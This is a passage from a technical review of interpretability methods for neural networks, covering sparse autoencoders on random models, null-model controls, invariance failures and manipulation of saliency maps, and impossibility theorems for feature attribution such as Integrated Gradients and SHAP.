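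Its example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to 0 predicts every output correctly, as does one that keeps only B and one that keeps both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation that keeps only B, because the real network outputs 1 but that explanation predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that keeps only A, which leaves the one with both units.

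To make this precise, the paper describes an explanatory task by the questions q that an explanation e should answer, the explanations it allows, and a measure of error D:

L(e) = average over q of D(the model's true answer to q, the answer that e gives)

The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest L. Adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. The researchers in the example knew which questions to add, but finding them for a large network is an unsolved problem.

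The two-unit example proves only that the problem is possible. For the claim that most current tasks are affected, the paper relies on other studies, including exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations. But identifiability depends on the question as much as on the network. For a given model and image, there is exactly one answer to how far the logit falls if certain pixels turn grey, but there are several answers to which pixels produced the prediction until someone chooses a baseline and a rule for dividing credit. A null model can't settle that choice, since maps from two baselines could both differ significantly from those of random networks.

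### Alternative views

One of the five alternative views the paper discusses is that the failures belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. For saliency maps, the alternative view is stronger than the reply suggests. A comparison with random networks can detect a failure like the near-identical cat and dog maps, but it took an analysis of the backward pass to explain it.

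Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should recover. The paper doesn't deny this, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose between explanations by simplicity and similar virtues. The paper accepts these as assumptions about which explanations to allow, but explanations can still tie on them, as in the two-unit network.

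A fourth view treats explanations as descriptive statistics of a function that make no causal claims. This fits the framework for questions about what the model outputs, but not for claims that a component carries out a step. Finally, pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness. The paper largely agrees, but argues that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null model. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

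### Sparse autoencoders on random models

A sparse autoencoder decomposes the activations inside a language model. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ, with most of the zⱼ equal to zero

Researchers hope that each direction dⱼ, called a feature, corresponds to one concept. To check this, they have a language model read passages that activate the feature and write a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Chance-level predictions score 0.5, and perfect predictions score 1.

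In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random values of the same mean and variance. In a separate control, they gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

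On the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues print two randomly chosen features from each of eight layers. These 16 features average 0.85 for the trained model and 0.84 for the untrained one. In the last four of those layers, the untrained model's features score higher, 0.87 against 0.79, but eight features are too few to show that this holds generally.

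Random models probably score well because their features are easy to describe. One fires on the word "vegetables" and scores 0.960. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, unless the word's vector keeps changing, as in the control. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words, and this measure did distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. In the last four layers, it averages 0.52 for the trained model's printed features and 0.09 for the untrained model's. The descriptions of the random models' features may be accurate, but a high score isn't evidence that a feature came from training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

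Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. One baseline froze the encoder, which determines which features are active, and another froze the decoder, which holds the features' directions. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

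The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing uses the single best feature to predict a concept such as sentiment. Editing swaps features to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
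| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, full training was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three runs of each. They conclude that the baselines match full training, and report baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for full training on both. But those two baseline scores come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines does about as well as full training on every measure.

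The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak null model. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction of length 1 to contain a learned component of length 0.6, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. The results still show that largely random parts can produce respectable scores, so a score is evidence of learning only when compared with a baseline.

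### Controls in a weather model

The October 2026 study of a weather-forecasting model by Lucatelli and colleagues is a good example of how to choose controls for attribution maps. They made four comparisons, using the trained model and five random versions of it:

| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Trained with random | Whether the map depends on the learned weights |
| Random with random | How alike maps are when only the random weights differ |
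| Trained with input | Whether the map mostly copies the input |
| Random with input | How much a map copies the input without any training |

The first two comparisons showed that training changed the Integrated Gradients maps more than a new set of random weights did. Maps of random noise would not show this pattern, because their similarity would be near zero in both comparisons.

The maps' spatial patterns had almost no correlation with the weather fields, so the maps weren't just copies of the input. But when the researchers ranked whole fields, such as temperature at one altitude, those with large input values tended to receive more attribution.

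They therefore ran removal tests with input size as a control. They replaced the 166 input fields one at a time with their training-data averages and recorded how far the forecast moved. The attributions predicted these changes better than input size did. In tests that removed inputs cumulatively, they never removed the target's own previous value, because the model copies it directly to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. Replacing fields with their averages favours Integrated Gradients, which used the average state of each field as its baseline, so the test removed inputs in much the same way as the method assumes.

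Five random models are too few to test a single map, since the smallest possible p would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Lucatelli and colleagues would have needed at least 19 random models to reach p = 0.05 for one forecast. They instead tested for differences across pools of 50 forecasts, so a significant result is evidence about how the method usually behaves on this model.

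## When the same predictions come with different maps

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training shaped a map, but two trained networks can make exactly the same predictions and have different maps. To prevent this, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance, an axiom that requires networks with equal outputs for all inputs to get the same attributions. The gradient and Integrated Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function a network computes. But a classifier has two sets of outputs, logits and probabilities, and equal probabilities do not guarantee equal logits.

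### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This addition also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit.

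One network has logits (x₁, 0) for its two classes, and a second network is the same except that 100x₂ is added to both logits. The table compares the two networks at the input (1, 1).

| | Original | With 100x₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (1, 0) | (101, 100) |
| Probability of the first class | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
| Integrated Gradients of the first logit, zero baseline | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
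| Gradient of the difference between the logits | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient of the first class's log-probability | (0.27, 0) | (0.27, 0) |

The second feature never affects the prediction, yet in the altered network its score is 100 times the first feature's. A removal test that measures the logit would support this score, because setting x₂ to 0 lowers the first logit from 101 to 1, even though the probability stays at 0.73. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy.

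*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. An altered version of the network gave the same probabilities, but heat maps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class. Heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

### Explaining a difference or a probability instead

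The obvious reply is to explain something that the added function cannot affect. It cancels in the difference between two logits, and also in the log-probability, whose gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ

Here Sᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its probability. The probabilities sum to 1, so any gradient shared by all the logits cancels out. A probability also depends on the other classes' logits. This is the usual objection to explaining it, but those logits are part of the answer when someone asks why the model chose one class over the others. With a logit difference, the user has to choose which class to compare against, and "dog rather than cat" may have a different map from "dog rather than wolf".

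This reply fully solves the problem of the shared function, but other problems remain. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the example, at x₁ = 5, the probability is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.007. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small disturbances, such as those from randomness in training, can easily outweigh gradients this small.

Nearly equal outputs can also have very different slopes. Adding the ripple 0.001 · sin(100,000x₂) to only the first logit changes the logit difference by at most 0.001, but changes its slope in x₂ by up to 100. Integrated Gradients is barely affected by this particular change, because completeness limits the ripple's effect on the score of x₂ to at most 0.002. Applying Integrated Gradients to the logit difference would therefore deal with both the ripple and the function shared by the two logits in this example.

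Two networks can also make the same predictions on every realistic image but have different gradient maps, because they differ on other inputs. Suppose x₂ is 0 in all real data. Networks with logits (x₁, 0) and (x₁ + 100x₂, 0) then give the same predictions on that data, but the gradients of their logit differences are (1, 0) and (1, 100). Both gradients are correct, since the networks would respond differently if x₂ changed. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on a more general theorem. If the data lie on a smooth surface in input space, the slopes perpendicular to that surface can take any values without changing the function on the data.

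### Why logit gradients still look meaningful

The gradient maps of ordinary networks often follow the object, which is puzzling if a logit's gradient can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images in each class look like. They treat exp(Sᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the probability density of image x occurring with class i. Computing class probabilities from these densities gives the ordinary softmax. If all classes are equally common, the logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of class i. They hypothesize that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

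To test this, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training objective, score matching, that pulled its implicit density towards the real distribution. A second had an objective that pushed the density away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

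| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Pushed away from the real distribution | 74.87 | 16.40 |

The networks with score matching and the gradient penalty also had cleaner gradient maps, which were better at identifying pixels that the researchers could replace without losing accuracy. The network with the worst density had the noisiest maps, so better densities did accompany better maps. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary networks, because the ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they have not explained why ordinary training would bring the density close to the real distribution.

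In another experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret, gradients from the networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on a removal test because it reflects what images of a class generally look like, even if it comes from a different model. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend either not using logit gradients for interpretation or using them only with networks trained in one of those two ways.

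### Shifting the inputs

Changing how an image is coded can also change its map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks for MNIST digits. One takes pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. The networks have the same weights. Only the biases in the first layer differ, by exactly enough to cancel the shift:

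new bias = old bias − w · m

where w is a unit's weights and m is the shift. Every unit then has the same activation as before, so the predictions and the input gradients are identical.

Kindermans and colleagues require a saliency method to give the same map for both networks, a property they call input invariance. They tested the uniform shift and one that adds a checkered pattern to every image.

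| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Same map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated Gradients, darkest pixel value as baseline | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient × input | Different map | Different map |
| LRP, basic rule | Different map | Different map |

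SmoothGrad gives the same result as whichever method it averages. The researchers also made a hand-drawn cat appear in several methods' maps of a digit by using another shift, small enough to leave the digit visible. A person would notice the cat, but the researchers point out that a misleading map of an audio clip or a text might be much harder to recognise.

Two models can make the same predictions but get different maps when their inputs are coded differently. For example, the linear model 2x₁ − x₂ outputs −1 at (1, 3), where gradient × input gives (2, −3). If we subtract 1 from both inputs, the matching model is 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and the input is (0, 2). The output and the gradient, (2, −1), stay the same, but gradient × input now gives (0, −2). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also changes from (2, −3) to (0, −2), because zero in the new coding corresponds to (1, 1) in the old one.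 If the baseline moves with the data, from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), Integrated Gradients gives (2, −3) again.

Both Integrated Gradients maps are valid, but they compare the input with different baselines. On MNIST, a zero baseline is a black image in one coding and a white image in the other. The darkest-pixel baseline fails with the checkered pattern because a uniformly dark image in the new coding is not the old black image with the pattern added. If users specify the baseline as a picture and code it in the same way as the input, no constant shift can change the map. They still have to choose the picture, and Kindermans and colleagues show that different choices give visibly different maps.

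The defence is weaker for gradient × input, which has no stated baseline. Whatever colour the software encodes as zero becomes the baseline, without the user noticing. ImageNet preprocessing usually subtracts the average colour, so zero often means a mid-grey, and the map cannot highlight anything of exactly that colour.

### Nearly identical images with different maps

Maps can also differ when the network stays the same and the image hardly changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, even when the direction of each change was random.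 The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence changed little.

Random noise mostly rearranged pixels within the bright areas and left the overall shape of the maps much the same. Changes chosen to disturb the map altered it far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about uses such as choosing where to take a biopsy, because an invisible change to the scan could lead a doctor to sample a different spot.

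Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can make its map resemble one chosen in advance, such as giving a photograph of a dog the map of a photograph of a cat. They tested the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution on VGG-16, with 100 images for each method. The maps closely resembled their targets for every method. No classification changed, and the median change in the network's whole output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

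Methods that don't use gradients can be unstable too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding noise to MNIST digits barely changed the predicted probability but sometimes changed the occlusion maps dramatically. The same happened with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for partly masked copies of the image.

### How curvature changes the gradient

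All the images that produce a given output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. The gradient's direction stays the same where the surface is flat, but where it bends sharply, a short step along it can change that direction a lot without changing the output. In a ReLU network, these surfaces are made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges.

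A network that returns the larger of two numbers has one such edge. It can compute the larger number as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The table shows its maps at two nearly identical inputs. In the last row, a smooth curve called the softplus replaces the ReLU.

| | Input (1.001, 1) | Input (1, 1.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1.001) |
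| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The softplus is (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), and the larger β is, the more closely it follows the ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks that use it. Let n(p) be the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1, and let d(p, q) be the distance between two images measured along the surface of equal output. Provided the gradient's size stays above some minimum,

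‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature nearby and C depends on the weights. A small bound guarantees a stable map, but a large one doesn't prove that the map is unstable. The distance along a folded surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images that look the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that images have so many pixels that tiny changes can combine into a large effect on the gradient. They illustrate this with a single unit g(w · x), and Bhusal and colleagues derive a curvature bound from the same kind of model. But the gradient of that model is always a multiple of w, so its map can become brighter or dimmer without the order of the pixels changing. The highest-ranked pixels can change only if the model is sensitive to at least two directions in the input, as is the network that returns the larger number.

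### Smoothing the map

The bound suggests a remedy, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. They keep the original network for predictions but compute the map from a copy that uses softplus with β around 1. For all six methods, this largely restored the original maps of the altered images. Changes that targeted the smoothed method itself could still alter its maps, but this was considerably harder. SmoothGrad did about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. For a single ReLU unit, the two methods are mathematically equivalent if SmoothGrad's noise has a particular distribution.

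Smoothing can make a map more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, smoothing also reduces a map's error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. In the example, the gradient at (1.001, 1) exactly predicts the effect of raising x₁ by 0.01, but it is off by 0.009 for lowering x₁ by the same amount, because x₂ then determines the output. The smoothed gradient is off by 0.005 for the increase and 0.004 for the decrease, so its mean squared error is about half as large.

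Smoothing does harm further from an edge. At (3, 1), the smoothed gradient is (0.88, 0.12), which gives x₂ some weight even though x₂ would have to rise by 2 before it affected the output.

Researchers have also tried to make the network itself smoother. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that gradient maps were more resistant to random noise after training with softplus units, a penalty on large weights or a penalty on curvature. Bhusal and colleagues added a blurring step inside adversarially trained networks, whose maps had become less stable relative to changes in the logits. Blurring improved this measure for gradient maps on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 13.12 to 11.77, where lower is better. Ordinary training still scored better on all three, with 11.03 on Fashion-MNIST, so blurring recovered only part of the stability lost through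 adversarial training.

### Measurements on recent networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues measured the stability of 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet-S images. Their measure, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in a map over several small changes to the image, so a lower value means a more stable map. Swin-B, like ViT-B/16, is a transformer.

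| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 1.939 | 0.204 |
| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 |
| Attention Rollout | not applicable | 0.090 | not applicable |

Averaging over noise made gradient maps two to four times as stable on these networks, but the averaged maps on ViT-B/16 were still only about as stable as plain gradient maps on ResNet-50. The figures are averages from one random seed, and a few extreme images inflate some of them. With only three changes sampled per image, the figures probably also understate how much a map can change.

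*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measured how many pixels are guaranteed to keep their place on the map when the image changes by up to a set amount. Gradient-based methods did about as poorly on convolutional networks as on the transformer ViT-B/16, so it is unclear whether transformers are generally worse. RISE did well on both types of network.

Training for stability can reduce accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compared several training methods on ViT-B/16 and ResNet50, and the one with the most robust maps had the worst predictive performance on both models. The loss of accuracy was much smaller in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which trained transformers to keep their maps consistent when an image is flipped or otherwise transformed. The stability score for ViT-B/16 rose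 from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points.

### Whether an unstable map can be right

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network rather than to the methods. A gradient map is supposed to show the network's sensitivity at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the change. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) similarly argues that we should expect stable scores only from a stable model.

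The network that returns the larger number supports this defence. At (1.001, 1), a tiny increase in x₁ raises the output and a tiny increase in x₂ does not, so (1, 0) correctly describes the effect of tiny changes and (0.5, 0.5) does not. But (1, 0) is a poor explanation of why the output is 1.001, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output only to 1, the value of x₂. x₁ gets all the credit because it is larger by 0.001, a difference that camera noise could reverse.

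*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats altered maps as a case of non-identifiability. It argues that if the questions a map is meant to answer determined the map, then changing the image without changing the answers would leave the map the same. This argument is persuasive for the question of why the network gave this output, since the output and the visible content stay the same. It doesn't apply to questions about slopes, because the slopes changed.

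Stability alone is no evidence that a map is right. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that simply minimising a map's sensitivity to the input produces the same map for every image. In Nishankar and colleagues' study, Attention Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but it ignores the class logits, so it can't explain why the model chose one class over another. The brightest pixel in its maps fell inside the box around the object 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a random point.

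For a single prediction, a user can add slight noise to the image, confirm that the output stays the same, and compute the map again. If the highlights move elsewhere in the image, the original highlights are a poor explanation of the prediction, even if both maps show the gradient correctly. If they stay in place, the map could still be wrong. The check is also weak against deliberate tampering, since random noise left the overall shape of Ghorbani and colleagues' maps largely intact, while deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered it.

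## When the same map fits different behaviour

Two networks can make the same predictions and have different maps. Two models can also have the same output and the same map for an input, yet respond in opposite ways when that input changes slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024, first posted in 2022) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this limits what anyone can infer from a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value and usually compares the output with the average output over a set of background inputs.

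### Three functions with one score

Suppose a model has a single feature x, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. The table shows three functions the model might compute. The second and third change slope at x = 0.75, and all three keep their final slope beyond x = 1.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.75 | Output at 1 | Integrated Gradients score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
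| x | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Rises with slope 4/3, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises with slope 2, then falls with slope −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

For the third function, Integrated Gradients adds 0.75 × 2 and 0.25 × (−2) to get 1. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is also 1. SHAP with the same baseline also gives 1.

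Raising x would raise the output of the first function but not of the other two, so the positive score doesn't show that raising x would raise the output. This matters for recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit rating, an applicant rated by the third function would lower their rating by earning slightly more. The score does correctly show that setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1 in all three cases.

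With two features, the scores may not determine how much the output changes when one is removed. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP both assign ½ to each feature in either function. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output of the first function by 1 and that of the second by ½.

### How to change a model without changing its map

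Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, as in the one-feature case. If there are many background inputs, their average output replaces the output at the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores:

scores of (f + λg) = scores of f + λ × (scores of g)

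Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. They also give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output. Together, these three properties make it possible to alter any model's behaviour without altering its map. Suppose x₁ is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and consider the function

B(x₁) = ReLU(x₁) − 4 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.75)

B rises from 0 to 0.75, then falls back to 0 at x₁ = 1. By completeness, its scores must sum to B(1) − B(0) = 0. Every other feature scores zero because B ignores it, so x₁ must also score zero. By linearity, adding B to a network of any size leaves the whole map unchanged. The network's output at the input also stays the same, but its slope in x₁ there falls by 3. Adding B to the function x produces the third function in the table, and adding other multiples of B can produce any slope.

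B also shows why a score of zero is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. The score for x₁ is zero at x₁ = 1, yet even a small change in x₁ changes the output. Someone checking whether a network relies on a watermark might find that the watermark scores zero and stop looking too soon.

This argument depends on the property about ignored features. Without it, a method could use the slope as the score of x₁ and give the rest of the total to x₂. That method would be complete and linear, and it would reveal the slope.

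### What "no better than guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a statistical test. The user asks whether the output rises, falls or stays flat as one feature changes near the input, and has some rule for getting from the scores to an answer. To keep it to yes or no, let the question be whether the output rises as the feature increases. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

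- **Sensitivity** is the probability of answering yes when the output does rise, for whichever model makes this probability lowest.
- **Specificity** is the probability of answering no when the output does not rise, again for the least favourable model.

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 each, so they sum to 2. Someone who ignores the map and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

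sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The table is enough to prove this for one feature. Whatever rule they follow, a user who sees the score 1 answers yes with some probability p, which is the same whichever function produced the score. The correct answer is yes for the first function, so the sensitivity can be at most p, and no for the third, so the specificity can be at most 1 − p.

The proof needs the set of possible models to include functions that behave one way near the input and another way further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since B takes only two ReLU units. The proof also needs the baseline, or at least some of the background inputs, to lie outside the region the question is about. Otherwise there would be nowhere to make the compensating change.

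The theorem need not hold for a more restricted set of models. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the slopes stay the same along the line from an all-zero baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients then equals gradient × input exactly, and dividing a feature's score by its value gives the slope, provided the value isn't zero. B isn't in this set because the 0.75 inside its second unit is a bias. So whether the theorem applies depends on what the user already knows about the model.

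The theorem shows that methods with both completeness and linearity can't be relied on for certain questions. Later papers have misdescribed it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that the two properties cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey present the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that methods must therefore disagree. But two methods with both properties could agree perfectly and both fail on those questions.

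Methods disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, all approximate the model with a simpler function, but over different neighbourhoods of the input and with different measures of error. Their scores differ partly because they describe the model's behaviour over different ranges of inputs.

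### How far the gradient's exemption goes

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For very small changes, it gives the right answer for every function in the table: +1, 0 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt the gradient only for such changes. If x falls from 1 to 0.5 in the third function, the slope of −2 implies that the output will rise by 1, but the output at 0.5 is 1, the same as at x = 1. Other functions with the same output and slope at x = 1 could have any value at 0.5.

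Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a user can learn about the rest of the function from the gradient. They start with all the functions the user considers possible, such as all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. They keep the functions that match the model's output at the input, and then keep only those that also match its explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels at randomly chosen points.

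By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. A bend within a tiny region around the input can give any function the required slope there without changing its values at the other points. The gradient is also uninformative if the user knows that the model is almost linear but may have tiny, steep ripples. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't make it informative unless there is also a limit on how fast it can change from one input to the next.

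A standard calculus result shows why that second limit matters. If the slope s changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after a step of size h the output differs from the gradient's prediction by at most βh²/2, so the direction of the effect is certain for any step shorter than 2|s|/β. With a slope of −2 and β = 40, any increase in the input smaller than 0.1 must lower the output. A ReLU network has no such β, because its slopes jump wherever two linear pieces meet.

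Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead supply the explanation with a radius around the input and a limit on how much the gradient varies within it. They prove that such an explanation is informative for all functions with bounded gradients. Adding a little noise to the input and recomputing the map is a rough way to check how much the gradient varies, but a few noisy copies can't guarantee that it is stable throughout the region.

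SHAP uses the model's behaviour over a much wider range of inputs, but it has the same limitation. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points. In the version they study, the SHAP scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any labels at the remaining points without changing the scores.

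They conclude that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That warning is reasonable in the case they have in mind, where someone, such as a person refused a loan, has only an output and an explanation. It goes too far for someone who has the network and can measure how it behaves near the input. Their definition also counts any reduction in complexity as informative, even one too small to be useful. An uninformative gradient still gives the correct slope at the input.

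### Worst cases and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the least favourable model, so it rules out a guarantee but gives no error rate. Nobody trains a network by adding bumps to it, and a method could be right about nearly every real network while its worst-case sum of sensitivity and specificity stayed at 1.

How often the sign of a score misleads depends on how the slope varies between the baseline and the input. Suppose, for example, that the path from the baseline to the input has two equal halves, and the slope in each half is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric about zero. The Integrated Gradients score has the sign of the sum of the two slopes. The score has the opposite sign to the slope at the input if the first slope has the opposite sign to the second and is larger in magnitude. These two conditions are independent and each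 has a probability of ½, so the sign misleads with a probability of ¼.

With more pieces the score gets worse. If the path has n equal pieces with independent, normally distributed slopes, the probability of a wrong sign is

arccos(1/√n) / π

The probability of a wrong sign is ¼ for two pieces, about 0.33 for four and 0.40 for ten, and it approaches ½ as the number of pieces grows. For any fixed number of pieces, the sign is still right more often than not, which is milder than the worst case. Slopes in a trained network also aren't independent from one piece to the next, and the more closely they agree along the path, the more often the sign will be right.

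We have some reason to expect mismatches in real networks, because the second function in the table is an ordinary case of saturation, which is common in the image classifier Inception. A score from a saturated output is poor evidence of what a small change to the actual photograph would do.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question first, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to answer it. They report that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For the third function, outputs of 1.02, 1 and 0.98 at x = 0.99, 1 and 1.01 show that the output falls as x increases.

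The drawback is that the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Even a coarse grid with three values per feature has 59,049 points for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so testing every combination is impossible.

A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. To find out whether brightening one region of a scan would raise the predicted risk, someone can try a few dozen amounts of brightening, running the model once for each. The answer covers only that region and that kind of change. The output could still change unexpectedly between the tested amounts, unless its slope has a known limit. If the slope never exceeds L in magnitude and the tested amounts are h apart, the output at any point in between is within Lh/2 of the output at the nearest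 tested amount. Someone also has to decide which region to test. They can use a saliency map to choose one, and the theorem does not rule out that use.

### What the axioms force a method to be

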